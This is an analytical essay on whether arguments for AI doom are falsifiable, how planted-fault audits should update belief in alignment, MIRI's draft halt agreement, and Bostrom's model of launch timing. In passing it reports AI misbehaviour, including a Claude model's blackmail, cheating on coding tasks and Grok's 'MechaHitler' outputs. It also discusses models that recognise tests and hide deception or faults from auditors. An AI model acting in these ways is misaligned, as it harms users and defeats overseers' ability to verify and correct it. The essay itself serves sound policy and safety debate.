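A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues argue that the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unfalsifiable. They want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it in time. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. In the book's main chapter on misalignment, they find an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but effectively no research on real models.

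The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of real misbehaviour, including blackmail by a Claude model, cheating on programming tasks, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They see "alien drives" at work. Barnett and colleagues answer that antisemitism and cheating are familiar human failings, and that most chatbots rarely behave this way. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training did not cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

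Yudkowsky and Soares discount this good behaviour because developers kept training the models until they seemed friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away anyone's behaviour this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be generous or could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in the poison without specific evidence.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the theory behind the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. But selection can shape an animal only through its genome, which contains nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think upbringing is a closer comparison. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest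 will very probably come to condemn it too.

Finally, Barnett and colleagues object to the idea that developers get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before an AI could kill everyone, when engineers can still correct it, from the time after, when every solution must already work. Barnett and colleagues see a continuum. They argue that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in the same middle range, where people can notice and fix faults. They point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this process.

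Matthew Barnett had made a related complaint before the essay. He had the impression that several people at MIRI put the chance of catastrophe without a global pause above 80 per cent, while his own estimate was below 20 per cent. He argued that a theory strong enough to justify such confidence should also yield new predictions about the years before the catastrophe, and he knew of no major prediction by MIRI in 20 years that events had confirmed.

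Other critics focus on why people believe in AI doom. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, recommends an essay by the blogger 1a3orn about "undefeatable" arguments for it. In Gyges's summary, people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because any particular argument convinced them, and having many arguments does not in itself strengthen the case. If that is right, refuting one argument would change few minds. Gyges says two developments should have changed them: strong AI turned out to need far too much computing power to emerge in somebody's basement, and human values turned out to be fairly easy to convey to a language model. Because the believers did not change their position, Gyges infers that they never based it on evidence.

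That inference is about the believers, who could hold a true belief for bad reasons. The two developments matter more. The need for computing power makes one route to disaster less likely, so anyone whose concern depended on that route should worry less. It also helps the case for a halt, because Gyges counts perhaps five companies that anyone needs to worry about, and five companies are much easier to inspect than thousands of basements. The point about values is weaker, because a model can describe what people value without pursuing it.

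The charge of unfalsifiability can apply to the forecast of disaster, to the claim that nobody can verify alignment, or to the standard of safety that a halt's supporters demand, and the answer differs in each case. Whether a halt could end depends on the safety standard, so showing that the forecast is unfalsifiable does not establish that a halt could never end, though critics sometimes draw that conclusion.

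### Whether anything could count against the forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of disaster is falsifiable in principle. It would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and everyone lived happily beside it for a century, but nobody should run that experiment. The opposite forecast, that ordinary trial and error will keep superintelligence safe, has the same problem, since it would be refuted only by a disaster. Being hard to test in advance therefore can't count against only one side.

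Many people in the debate give a probability instead of a flat prediction. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that every such figure is a subjective degree of belief, not a measured frequency. No single outcome can refute an estimate of 10 per cent. It is fairer to ask which observations would raise or lower the estimate, and a person who can't name any is open to the charge that no evidence could change their mind.

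Yudkowsky has replied to complaints like Matthew Barnett's by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. This is sometimes true. Nobody can predict the second in which a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Physicists know this because they have observed huge numbers of such atoms, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. Many forecasts of an endpoint also come with predictions about the path. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also calculate where telescopes will see it next week.

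The best reply is that the danger may give no early warning. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the relevant behaviour may emerge only in very capable systems. Today's models may be unable to carry out a long deception, but there is reason to worry if a person can already work out how a cleverer model would do it. S.K.'s point-by-point rebuttal, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, adds that no known model could take over the world or survive without human help. A model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now, so the absence of plots is only weak evidence that it doesn't want to.

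Good behaviour by AI models is weak evidence, but it isn't worthless. If catching a model in a plot would make someone more worried, then by the rules of probability, not catching one must make them at least slightly less worried. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that friendly chatbots are poor evidence about superintelligence, but they can't count every incident in favour of their theory while treating years of good behaviour as irrelevant.

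The six kinds of misbehaviour do little to settle the matter. S.K. disputes that they are simply human, citing GPT-4o, a chatbot that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it online. S.K. also says nobody had deliberately manipulated Grok, whose developer had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Human drives would be little comfort anyway, S.K. adds, since humans have committed genocide. Whether the behaviour is human or alien matters less than whether the developers intended it, and they didn't. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and Barnett and colleagues' view equally well, because Barnett and colleagues expect faults like these and expect developers to fix them.

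The two sides disagree about something observable before superintelligence. If Barnett and colleagues are right, a repair that works on one generation of models should need only modest changes for the next. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, repairs should eventually start to fail as models learn to recognise tests and act independently. Both sides could record now how often they expect repairs to carry over. The test would be incomplete, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure only once an AI is able to win, but the results could still count against either side.

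The critics are right that anyone who is 99 per cent sure of extinction needs a theory with a better record than this one. They have a much weaker case against someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent and considers that too high a risk, because an estimate that low can rest on uncertainty alone. Most politicians who favour a halt need only the lower figure to make their case.

### Whether anything could count against the claim about verification

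The claim that nobody can currently verify alignment is easy to test. If it is true, investigators who examine models with hidden faults, without being told what the faults are, should miss many of them, and so far they have. A new method that found nearly all the faults, even in kinds of models its inventors had never seen, would be strong evidence against the claim, and such a method could appear next year.

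Supporters of a halt could dismiss any successful verification method by saying that it wouldn't work on the next, more capable model. That may be true each time, but someone who always says it has accepted Yampolskiy's view that verification is permanently impossible, and should stop calling the halt temporary. Supporters can avoid this by specifying in advance which models a method has to work on, and how well, before they would accept it for the next level of capability.

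### Whether anyone could meet the standard

A standard is neither true nor false, so critics who call the standard for ending a halt unfalsifiable mean that nobody could ever meet it. They would be right if it required proof that an AI will never cause a disaster.

In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's writers answer "No". They say such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because it would cover an idealised system and the real one may differ. For example, an engineer might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that no program can alter a certain memory cell, but attackers have found that rapidly changing the cells on either side can disturb it electrically and change what it stores. The writers also approve of society taking justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, rather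 than one with faulty seatbelts that a careful driver might pull over to fix.

MIRI's writers answer the charge that they want a proof by arguing that disaster is the default. Their case for a halt then depends on that forecast, which is the hardest part to test. They also don't say in that answer what lesser evidence would satisfy them, and a legislator would need to know. Someone who wants a halt because a 10 per cent risk is too high can answer the charge more easily, by naming the risk they would accept and the evidence that would show the risk was that low.

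### How much a clean audit should change a belief

An example with invented numbers shows how much such evidence should change a regulator's belief. Suppose the regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or deceptive, and gives it an audit that 95 per cent of aligned models and 80 per cent of deceptive models pass. Out of 100 models of each kind, 175 would pass, and 95 of those would be aligned. If the model passes, the regulator's confidence that it is aligned should therefore rise from 50 to about 54 per cent.

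If only 5 per cent of deceptive models pass, 95 of the 100 models that passed would be aligned, and the belief that a model is aligned should rise to 95 per cent. The model passes in both cases, but the second result is stronger evidence because the audit is better at catching deception.

In general, let $p$ be the belief before the audit, $a$ the share of aligned models that pass and $d$ the share of deceptive ones that pass. After a pass, the belief should be

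$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)d}$$

The formula also applies to people who start out more pessimistic. The last column of this table assumes that the model passes three good audits, and that fooling one audit doesn't make a deceptive model more likely to fool the others.

| Belief before | After the poor audit ($d$ = 80%) | After the good audit ($d$ = 5%) | After three independent good audits |
|---|---|---|---|
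| 50% | 54% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 16% | 98.6% |

Even someone who starts at 1 per cent, which is close to MIRI's position, can end up nearly convinced. Only someone who starts at exactly 0 or 100 per cent will stay there whatever the audits find.

The figures in the last column depend heavily on the assumption that the audits are independent. A model that can detect one audit would probably detect the next, and three audits that use the same tools may provide little more evidence than one. A regulator would want audits that work in different ways, such as one that examines behaviour and one that examines the network's internal activity.

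Everything else depends on $d$, which a regulator can't assume is 5 per cent but could measure with planted faults. If auditors working blind examined 59 models with planted faults and caught every fault, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of faults like these. The auditors would have to examine fault-free models too, because an auditor who flags every model never misses a fault. Current tools fall far short of this standard. In the planted-fault audit by Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator found the fault in only 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group. If auditors caught deceptive models only that often, a clean result would raise a regulator's belief that a model is not deceptive from 50 per cent to about 55.

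Researchers could do all this during a halt, since it requires no model more capable than existing ones. A strict safety standard can therefore be met if it requires audits with known error rates. A regulator needs more than clean results if the audit is poor, but nobody can supply proof of safety.

### Applying the result to stronger models

An error rate measured on today's models may not hold for a more capable model, which may hide its faults better. If a halt ended in a single step, with one set of good audits followed by unrestricted development, it would depend on those audits working on models far more capable than any they had been tested on.

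Governments could instead end the halt in stages. The monitored project would train a model slightly more capable than any before, plant faults in copies of it, and measure the auditors' error rate again. If the rate stayed low, the project could take another step. If it rose, the project would stop until the auditors improved. Barnett and colleagues should support this plan, because it is the trial and error they recommend, with inspectors present. The plan works if capabilities grow gradually. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the decisive change comes when an AI becomes able to win, auditors could pass every earlier stage and still fail at that one, so the steps would have to be small and the project would need strong containment from the beginning.

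A law could set out most of this in advance: the error rate auditors must achieve, the kinds of fault they must find, the body that runs the trials, and the size of each step. A number chosen in 2026 may turn out to be wrong, so the law would need a way to revise it. But revising a number in public is harder than quietly deciding that the evidence is never good enough, or that it is good enough now because a rival is catching up.

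The law also has to settle what happens if the people in charge can't agree on whether to continue the halt. If the halt has no end date, disagreement keeps it in force. If it expires after five years unless legislators renew it, disagreement lets development resume. Supporters who believe disaster is the default outcome will want a halt with no end date. Those who think the risk is real but modest may prefer one that expires, especially if they expect a long delay to cost lives.

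## What a halt would stop and what delay would cost

How many people would die because of a delay depends on what it delays. Proposals for a halt differ widely in what they would leave legal, though critics often say that a halt would end all beneficial AI development. MIRI's draft agreement is one of the strictest proposals, so this criticism is more likely to be true of it than of most others.

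### What MIRI's draft would allow

The draft would stop progress towards more capable general AI while keeping existing AI in use. Scher and colleagues also want explicit exemptions for safe AI that does a specific job, such as driving a car.

| Activity | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed, under monitoring if it takes more than 16 H100s |
| Safe AI for a specific job | Encouraged, with explicit exemptions |
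| Training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Allowed without permission |
| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approval and approved methods |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Allowed up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Research that makes general AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train | Banned |

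The charge is therefore false as stated, but a lot would stop. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using both, but nobody could train a new general model with that much compute. The pause in the American bill would start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so it would still allow such models.

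Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to be more capable by the time the agreement starts than they were in 2025, "potentially much more", because training methods are still improving. If the methods keep improving 3-fold a year until then, a model trained at the limit could match gpt-oss-120B in about a year and a half. The research ban is meant to stop the improvement once the agreement starts.

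They admit that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities and the American lead in AI, and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They hope the research ban will do negligible damage outside AI. That is optimistic, because people in other fields use general models too. A program that only reads X-rays could keep improving under an exemption, but an assistant that reads a patient's whole file and looks up relevant trials improves mostly when the general model behind it does, and that model would barely change.

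A halt might not let people keep using every existing model. Scher and colleagues write that if a trained system could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as new training. They wrote this in 2025, and models have become much more capable since. The later a halt starts, the more likely it is to restrict models that people already rely on.

### The benefits that critics expect

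The largest hoped-for benefit is medical. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines superintelligence regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, curing cancer without side effects, and restoring old people to youthful health. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom, whose 2014 book on superintelligence drew wide attention to its dangers, replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day.

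Like the fears, these hopes concern a system that nobody has built. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of that level would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach most patients. So a halt would probably first mean less useful software and slower research, and most of the lives lost to the delay would be lost later, if at all.

Other critics deny that superintelligence is coming soon. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist" and compares the scenario he fears to science fiction. But legislatures can ban something before it exists, as Britain did when it outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001.

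Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a similar argument by comparing AI to aircraft. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) reported his view that discussing AI safety now is like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had invented. In Seoul in October 2026, he was still opposing a slowdown. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reported him saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no system able to dominate humanity will suddenly appear.

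The comparison with jets works if people can survive the early failures of AI. A jet crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, and investigators learn from the wreckage. An engine also can't recognise that it is being tested, whereas an AI system might. If LeCun is right that AI will advance gradually, surviving the early failures is less of a concern, but someone still has to be able to check his "proper safety standards". Alexandr Wang, the AI chief at LeCun's former employer, Meta, sees the timing differently. He wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports, and warned that people could lose control of it.

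These two criticisms are hard to combine, because banning superintelligence now delays few cures if it is decades away. Each day of delay can only mean 170,000 preventable deaths if superintelligence is close, in which case its dangers are close too. A critic can avoid the conflict by arguing that superintelligence is distant but that limits on training would hold back useful, ordinary models today. That is a good objection to MIRI's draft but a much weaker one to a ban that affects only superintelligence.

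### Alignment research without stronger models

A halt might also slow the alignment research meant to make it unnecessary. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued this in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. She reasoned that people almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they need to watch it, correct it and try again. A pause would have forced alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

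Belrose cites the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence, treating it as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers had no capable general model to study, so they mostly developed theories and ran occasional toy experiments. She notes that MIRI, a leader in this work, later admitted that its efforts had failed.

No pause followed, and researchers did learn things from stronger models that they probably could not have learned from GPT-4. They measured how models respond to being tested, and found that some can control what they write in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 agents find repairs for known alignment failures. All of this supports Belrose. But in September 2026, after researchers had had access to stronger models for more than two years, Hubinger wrote that the field had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Stronger models had also brought new problems,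 and OpenAI's newest flagship at that time was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Nobody can know how much progress researchers would have made by spending those years on GPT-4.

The objection also depends on when the halt begins. A halt in 2023 would have prevented the work with Opus 4.8, while one that begins now could let researchers keep using that model and others like it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted faults in Llama 3.3 70B, which also already exists. Researchers could do years of useful work on such models, but they couldn't study problems that appear only in more capable ones.

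Belrose also worried about what happens when a pause ends. She assumed that the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, so developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause in training, and 256 times as much after 20 years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, capabilities could jump, leaving little time to notice and correct faults. This is a serious problem for a pause that covers only training. MIRI's draft partly avoids it by widening the ban to include research into more efficient AI chips. Governments could also lift the limits in stages.

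### When precaution forbids itself

People who can't tell which danger is greater may turn to the precautionary principle. Under its strong form, nobody may do anything that might cause serious harm until they can show that it won't. Advanced AI fails that test. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions can also cause serious harm, so the strong form forbids them too and leaves no permitted option.

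Supporters of a halt can't prove that it would be safe, either. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a pause that exempts national security could shift AI work to the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to accept one later, when it would help more.

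One reply is to limit the precautionary principle to irreversible catastrophes. Sunstein, who criticises the broad principle, has defended a narrower one for catastrophic risks. This limit favours a halt, because extinction is permanent and a legislature can repeal a halt. Deaths during the delay are also irreversible, but the survivors could still change the policy.

However, the reply works only for a halt that people could end. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium might become permanent, partly because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. A permanent tyranny set up to enforce the halt would also be an irreversible catastrophe. So the narrower principle supports a halt with a workable way to end it and tight limits on the enforcers' powers, but it doesn't settle how long the halt should last.

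### Counting the people alive now

A rough calculation can show how much a halt would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Suppose, in the critics' favour, that developers could launch a superintelligence today and that a safe one would end all these deaths at once. Suppose also that the launch carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and count only people alive now.

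If launching today carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, the expected share of people who survive is 90 per cent. If developers wait ten years, 7.5 per cent of people die of other causes in the meantime, and the remaining 92.5 per cent face whatever risk is left. A ten-year halt therefore saves lives on balance only if it cuts the risk to below about 2.7 per cent, because 97.3 per cent of 92.5 is 90. A one-year halt only has to cut it to about 9.3 per cent.

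In general, if $p$ is the risk of launching now and $d$ is the share of people who die during the halt, the halt breaks even when the later risk is

$$1-\frac{1-p}{1-d}$$

| Risk if launched now | Break-even risk after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | Cannot break even | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |
| 5% | 4.3% | 1.3% | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |
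| 10% | 9.3% | 6.5% | 2.7% | Cannot break even |
| 25% | 24.4% | 22.1% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 45.9% | 41.2% |

A halt "cannot break even" if more people would die during it than the launch would be expected to kill, even if the halt removed the risk completely. At a 10 per cent risk, this happens after about 13 years. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify their agreement, but they expect the agreement might last for decades. On these assumptions, a count of people alive now would not support a halt of that length at a 10 per cent risk. It would at a 50 per cent risk, because a 20-year halt would then only have to reduce the risk to 41 per cent.

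The assumption that superintelligence would immediately end all deaths heavily favours the critics. If superintelligence prevented only half of them, a ten-year halt would break even at about 6.4 per cent instead of 2.7. An adviser who hears the figure of 170,000 deaths a day should ask how many of them superintelligence would prevent, and how soon.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom counts years of life rather than lives, which makes launching look much better. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, and $x$ is the risk that everyone dies, launching increases life expectancy when

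$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

That is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Adding up years of life can give odd answers, as the 97 per cent figure shows. Bostrom notes that $x$ can also stand for the share of people who die. By the formula, a launch certain to kill 96 people in every 100 would then be justified, because the other four would live so long. Few people would accept that, even if the average life became longer.

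Bostrom then lets developers wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$, and the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are $m_0$ and $m_1$, the best time to launch is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

If the formula gives zero or less, the best time is now. With his death rates, 1/40 before the launch and 1/1400 after it, the formula gives these waits:

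| Risk at the start | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

In Bostrom's model, a long wait is unnecessary if the risk of launching falls quickly, and waiting can be pointless if the risk is low and falls slowly. The optimal wait is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly, but if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

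Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He chose a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people's deaths are decades away. At his rate, 22 per cent of the people alive now would die within ten years, about three times the share that current death rates suggest. If the annual death rate, $m_0$, is 0.75 per cent instead, the best wait increases from none to nearly five years when the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

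In his more detailed models, waiting usually looks better if people care less about years in the distant future, and worse if life after a successful launch would be much more enjoyable. His advice depends most on when a pause would do the most good. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can study that system and use it to help with the research. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

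Bostrom's plan is almost the opposite of MIRI's. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once such a system exists, it might escape or automate further AI research. Bostrom's plan also needs a safe way to study the system. In his model of safety testing, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time. A system that can recognise tests might never fail one, so developers would learn much less from its clean record than they would in his model.

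In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, which he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. But Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, and in the preface to an online version of the paper he stresses that other important factors affect the best timing. Someone who quotes the 97 per cent figure in a legislature is unlikely to mention either caveat.

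### Future generations and other omissions

Both calculations leave out people not yet born, a large omission because extinction would also prevent all later generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching AGI with the other dangers that could destroy civilisation during a delay. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves humanity's chances by more than those dangers reduce them.

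Suppose the other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, a figure invented for illustration. If only humanity's survival counts, a ten-year halt breaks even when it cuts the risk from launching AI from 10 per cent to about 9.1 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent when counting lives. Even so, Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Waiting would stop being worthwhile if the other dangers were great enough or safety research stalled.

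A legislator doesn't have to value future people as much as living ones to care about human extinction. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter points out that living people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agrees, and says he wouldn't endorse his paper's moral viewpoint as the whole truth, but adds that governments mostly serve current citizens. That is roughly true of budgets, but it hardly shows that voters would be indifferent to extinction.

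Deaths aren't the only risk. Another commenter fears that a few powerful people could align a superintelligence to themselves and permanently dominate everyone else. A halt would postpone that danger along with the cures, but it could also turn out badly if the powerful ran it for their own benefit.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart disease. A patient usually decides whether to have surgery, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk, including people who refused. Bostrom also argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A healthy 20-year-old is more likely than an 80-year-old to survive a long delay.

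Finally, people might live longer even without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that better anti-ageing medicine would make a longer delay worthwhile, because fewer people would die in the meantime. He suggests that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years. MIRI's draft would still allow medical AI built for a specific job, so a government could fund anti-ageing research that uses it during a halt and reduce the harm caused by the delay.

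A short halt is fairly easy to justify if it produces even modest progress on safety. Justifying a halt that lasts decades requires either a high estimate of the risk or strong concern for people not yet born, and its advocates should say which they rely on. Critics who argue that people would die because of the delay should also say when they expect superintelligence to arrive and how many deaths it would prevent.
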